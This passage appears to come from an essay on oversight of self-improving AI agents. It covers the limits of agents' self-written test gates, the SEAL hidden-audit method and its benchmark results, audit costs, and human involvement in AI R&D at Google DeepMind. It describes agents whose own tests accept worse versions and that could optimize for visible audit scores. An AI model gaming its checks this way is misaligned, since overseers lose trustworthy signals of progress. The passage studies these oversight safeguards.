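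If the distance is 0.2, the two error rates add up to at least 0.8, so at least one of them must be 0.4 or more. Suppose good versions pass the agent's tests 95 percent of the time, bad ones pass 75 percent of the time, and there is no other useful evidence. A gate that accepts every version that passes then rejects 5 percent of the good versions and accepts 75 percent of the bad ones, so its error rates add up to the minimum of 0.8. If half of all new versions are bad, 44 percent of those it accepts will be bad. A stricter gate would accept fewer bad versions, but only by rejecting more good ones.

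The signal strength used earlier for automatic checkers is $J = 1 - \alpha - \beta$ for this gate, so $J$ can never exceed the distance. Moya and colleagues' two training records are identical, so the distance is zero and no gate can do better than chance.

Self-written tests may still be useful despite the bound. If an agent writes tests that good versions pass and bad ones fail, the distance may be close to 1 and the bound hardly matters. More tests help only if they separate good versions from bad ones in some new way, which is unlikely when the tests and the program are based on the same misunderstanding of the game. A self-score that is 1.00 for every version adds nothing to the distance, though the code and the visible feedback may still contribute.

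### The hidden audit

The remedy that Guo and colleagues propose is to add evidence from outside. Their Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop, or SEAL, keeps the agent's tests for debugging but takes away their power to decide. Before a new version can replace the current one, a program plays both versions through a fixed set of hidden games. These games are separate from the ones used to measure the true score. If $b$ is the current version's audit score and $c$ is the new one's, SEAL accepts the new version when

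$$c \ge b - \max(\delta_{\min},\, \rho\,|b|),$$

where $\delta_{\min}$ and $\rho$ set how large a drop it will tolerate. Otherwise it restores both the old program and the old tests. The agent learns only whether SEAL accepted or rejected its version.

The tolerance allows for luck in a small sample of games, but losses can add up. Suppose $\rho$ is 0.1 and the current version scores 20. SEAL accepts a new version that scores 18, and the next one is then compared with 18 instead of 20. Ten successive 10% losses would bring the score down to about 7 without a single rejection.

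Guo and colleagues compared SEAL with several weaker protections. One let the agent change its tests only by making them stricter, which comes close to Lu's condition that a new verifier accept nothing the old one would have rejected. Another required each new program to beat a trivial one. A third, the self-test gate, worked like SEAL but relied on the agent's own tests. The table gives average true scores in Breakout over three runs. The number after ± is half the difference between the best and worst runs.

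| Model | No protection | Stricter tests only | Must beat trivial program | Self-test gate | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 ± 5.2 | 4.5 ± 3.1 | 3.0 ± 2.2 | 6.8 ± 2.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 ± 0.8 | 8.4 ± 1.4 | 8.1 ± 1.4 | 13.4 ± 5.8 | 30.0 ± 9.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 ± 4.5 | 2.4 ± 3.6 | 3.9 ± 1.9 | 12.8 ± 9.4 | 13.5 ± 8.9 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 ± 17.9 | 9.3 ± 2.1 | 8.5 ± 6.1 | 7.6 ± 3.4 | 35.1 ± 26.0 |
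| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 ± 2.2 | 11.7 ± 3.2 | 7.9 ± 1.4 | Timed out | 20.9 ± 9.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 ± 3.9 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 5.4 ± 3.1 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 15.2 ± 7.6 |

Rules about the tests did not help much. Requiring stricter tests lowered the average for four of the six models, and so did requiring a win over a trivial program. An agent can make its tests stricter in ways unrelated to playing well, and a program can beat a trivial one while playing worse than its predecessor.

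SEAL gave the highest average for every model, but the runs varied widely. Doubao's best and worst runs with SEAL were 52 points apart, so the worst scored below 18, less than the average run with no protection. Gemini is the only model for which the published figures are enough to conclude that every run with SEAL beat every run without it. Still, all six averages rose, which would happen once in 64 times if SEAL made no difference and each model were equally likely to do better or worse.

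Whether the audit has to come from outside is less clear. In the table, the self-test gate does no better on average than no protection. But Guo and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison in which every condition got the same number of new versions to try. The average score there was 7.7 with no protection, 13.9 with the self-test gate and 15.4 with SEAL, so the agent's own tests achieved about four-fifths of SEAL's gain. GPT-5.5's score with the self-test gate also varied widely, from 7.2 in one comparison to 19.9 in the other. With so few runs, we can't be confident how much an outside audit adds, but we can be fairly confident that some way of going back to an older version helps.

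Keeping the audit scores secret seems to matter too. When agents could see them, the average true score was lower for five models and the same for the sixth. Doubao's fell from 35.1 to 12.7, which accounts for much of the overall difference and may partly be luck. There is still good reason to expect some effect. Ten accept-or-reject answers can form only 1,024 different sequences, so an agent can learn very little about the hidden games from them, but if it sees exact scores, it can optimize for those too.

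In three other games, SEAL improved the result in 9 of 12 comparisons, left two unchanged and made one slightly worse. DeepSeek's average in Ms. Pac-Man rose from 204 to 1,092, and GPT-5.5's in Space Invaders from 272 to 640. Both scores are still far below the human reference. In Pong, two models' programs got the worst possible score with or without SEAL, because its gate protects good versions and these agents never found one.

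The audit can also lead to the wrong choice. In a longer run, SEAL accepted a version whose audit score rose from 12.7 to 14.2, although its true score fell from 17.6 to 13.8. It then rejected all 19 later versions. This prevented further damage but also ended progress, leaving the program worse than when its decline began.

### What people supply for each task type

SEAL needs neither a person nor another language model to judge each version, partly because Atari games have a built-in score. For other types of task, someone has to provide a scoring program, choose hidden tasks that resemble real use, decide how large a drop in score to tolerate, and keep all of this out of the agent's reach. The scoring program can make the same errors as any other fixed checker.

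For an agent that files expense reports, people would need to collect a set of reports, including awkward cases, and establish the right decision on each. If the company lowered its limit for client dinners, people would have to update the hidden reports, or SEAL would reject agents that follow the new policy. The hidden audit is therefore the kind of fixed, human-designed mechanism that Liu and van der Schaar expect to fail when tasks change. But it fits the division of work they prefer, since people set the bounds and the agent can organise its own learning within them.

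The cost of the audit depends on how small a decline it has to catch. Suppose the current version succeeds on 80 percent of tasks. If the two versions' results were independent, each version would have to attempt about 512 hidden tasks for a drop of 5 percentage points to stand out from chance (two standard errors). At the earlier price of $500 per task, that comes to $256,000, about as much as the 500 training tasks in the original illustration. Giving both versions the same tasks reduces the number needed. If their results differ on only 15 percent of the tasks, about 240 tasks would be enough, at a cost of $120,000. An audit that only has to catch collapses could be far smaller.

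People pay this once per task type if the hidden tasks stay secret and up to date, and can then reuse the audit for many versions of the agent. On expert-judged tasks, they also pay each time they use the audit. If an expert charged $50 per result, judging 30 results from each of ten new versions would cost $15,000, compared with the $5 million for judging every rollout in training. However, 30 results per version are enough to detect only a large decline.

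### Human involvement at Google DeepMind

Labs already use agents to help build new models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and concludes that AI is automating some of the work while humans remain involved.

The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that AI writes more than 75 percent of Google DeepMind's production code. It also reports that the share of code changes with heavy AI involvement rose from about 44 percent in April to 91 percent in September, but that around 88 percent of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. If the 91 and 88 percent figures cover the same set of changes, at least 79 percent of those changes involved both heavy AI use and human help.

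The lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic in an interview with the *Financial Times* on November 29. According to The News International, he described recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. But *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) notes that this phrase was the newspaper's summary, not a direct quotation, and that the interview gave no figure for how much the technique had helped. There is a more concrete example from 2025, when the lab's AlphaEvolve agent made a key part of Gemini's software 23 percent faster and cut total training time by about 1 percent.

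The October finding and the November statement could both be true. Google released three more Gemini 4 models in between, and AI can contribute a great deal to a model without making research as a whole much faster. Kavukcuoglu also has an interest in telling investors that the lab's methods work. He did say that Google would keep human oversight.

Other evidence suggests that the work left to people is mainly judging. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the day after the interview, states that people still set research priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave agents thousands of dollars' worth of computing time to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper the agents had not seen. The best attempt achieved 15 percent of the improvement from the paper's technique.

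None of this measures how much supervision a new task type needs. The 88 percent figure is the share of code changes that involved a person, not the time that person spent. For 1,000 changes, it could mean about 73 hours of human work at five minutes per change, or 880 hours at an hour per change. The other 12 percent may also have depended on people, such as engineers who had written the tests earlier.

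The figure also comes only from software engineering, which has unusually many tests and records, and it describes people steering an agent as it works rather than building the tasks and verifiers to train it. Kavukcuoglu's statement concerns the quality of the models and the pace of releases, both of which could improve whether human effort per task type rose, fell or stayed the same. To find out how that effort changed, a lab would have to record the hours its staff and contractors spent on tasks, verifiers and audits for each new task type, and compare the tenth type with the hundredth.
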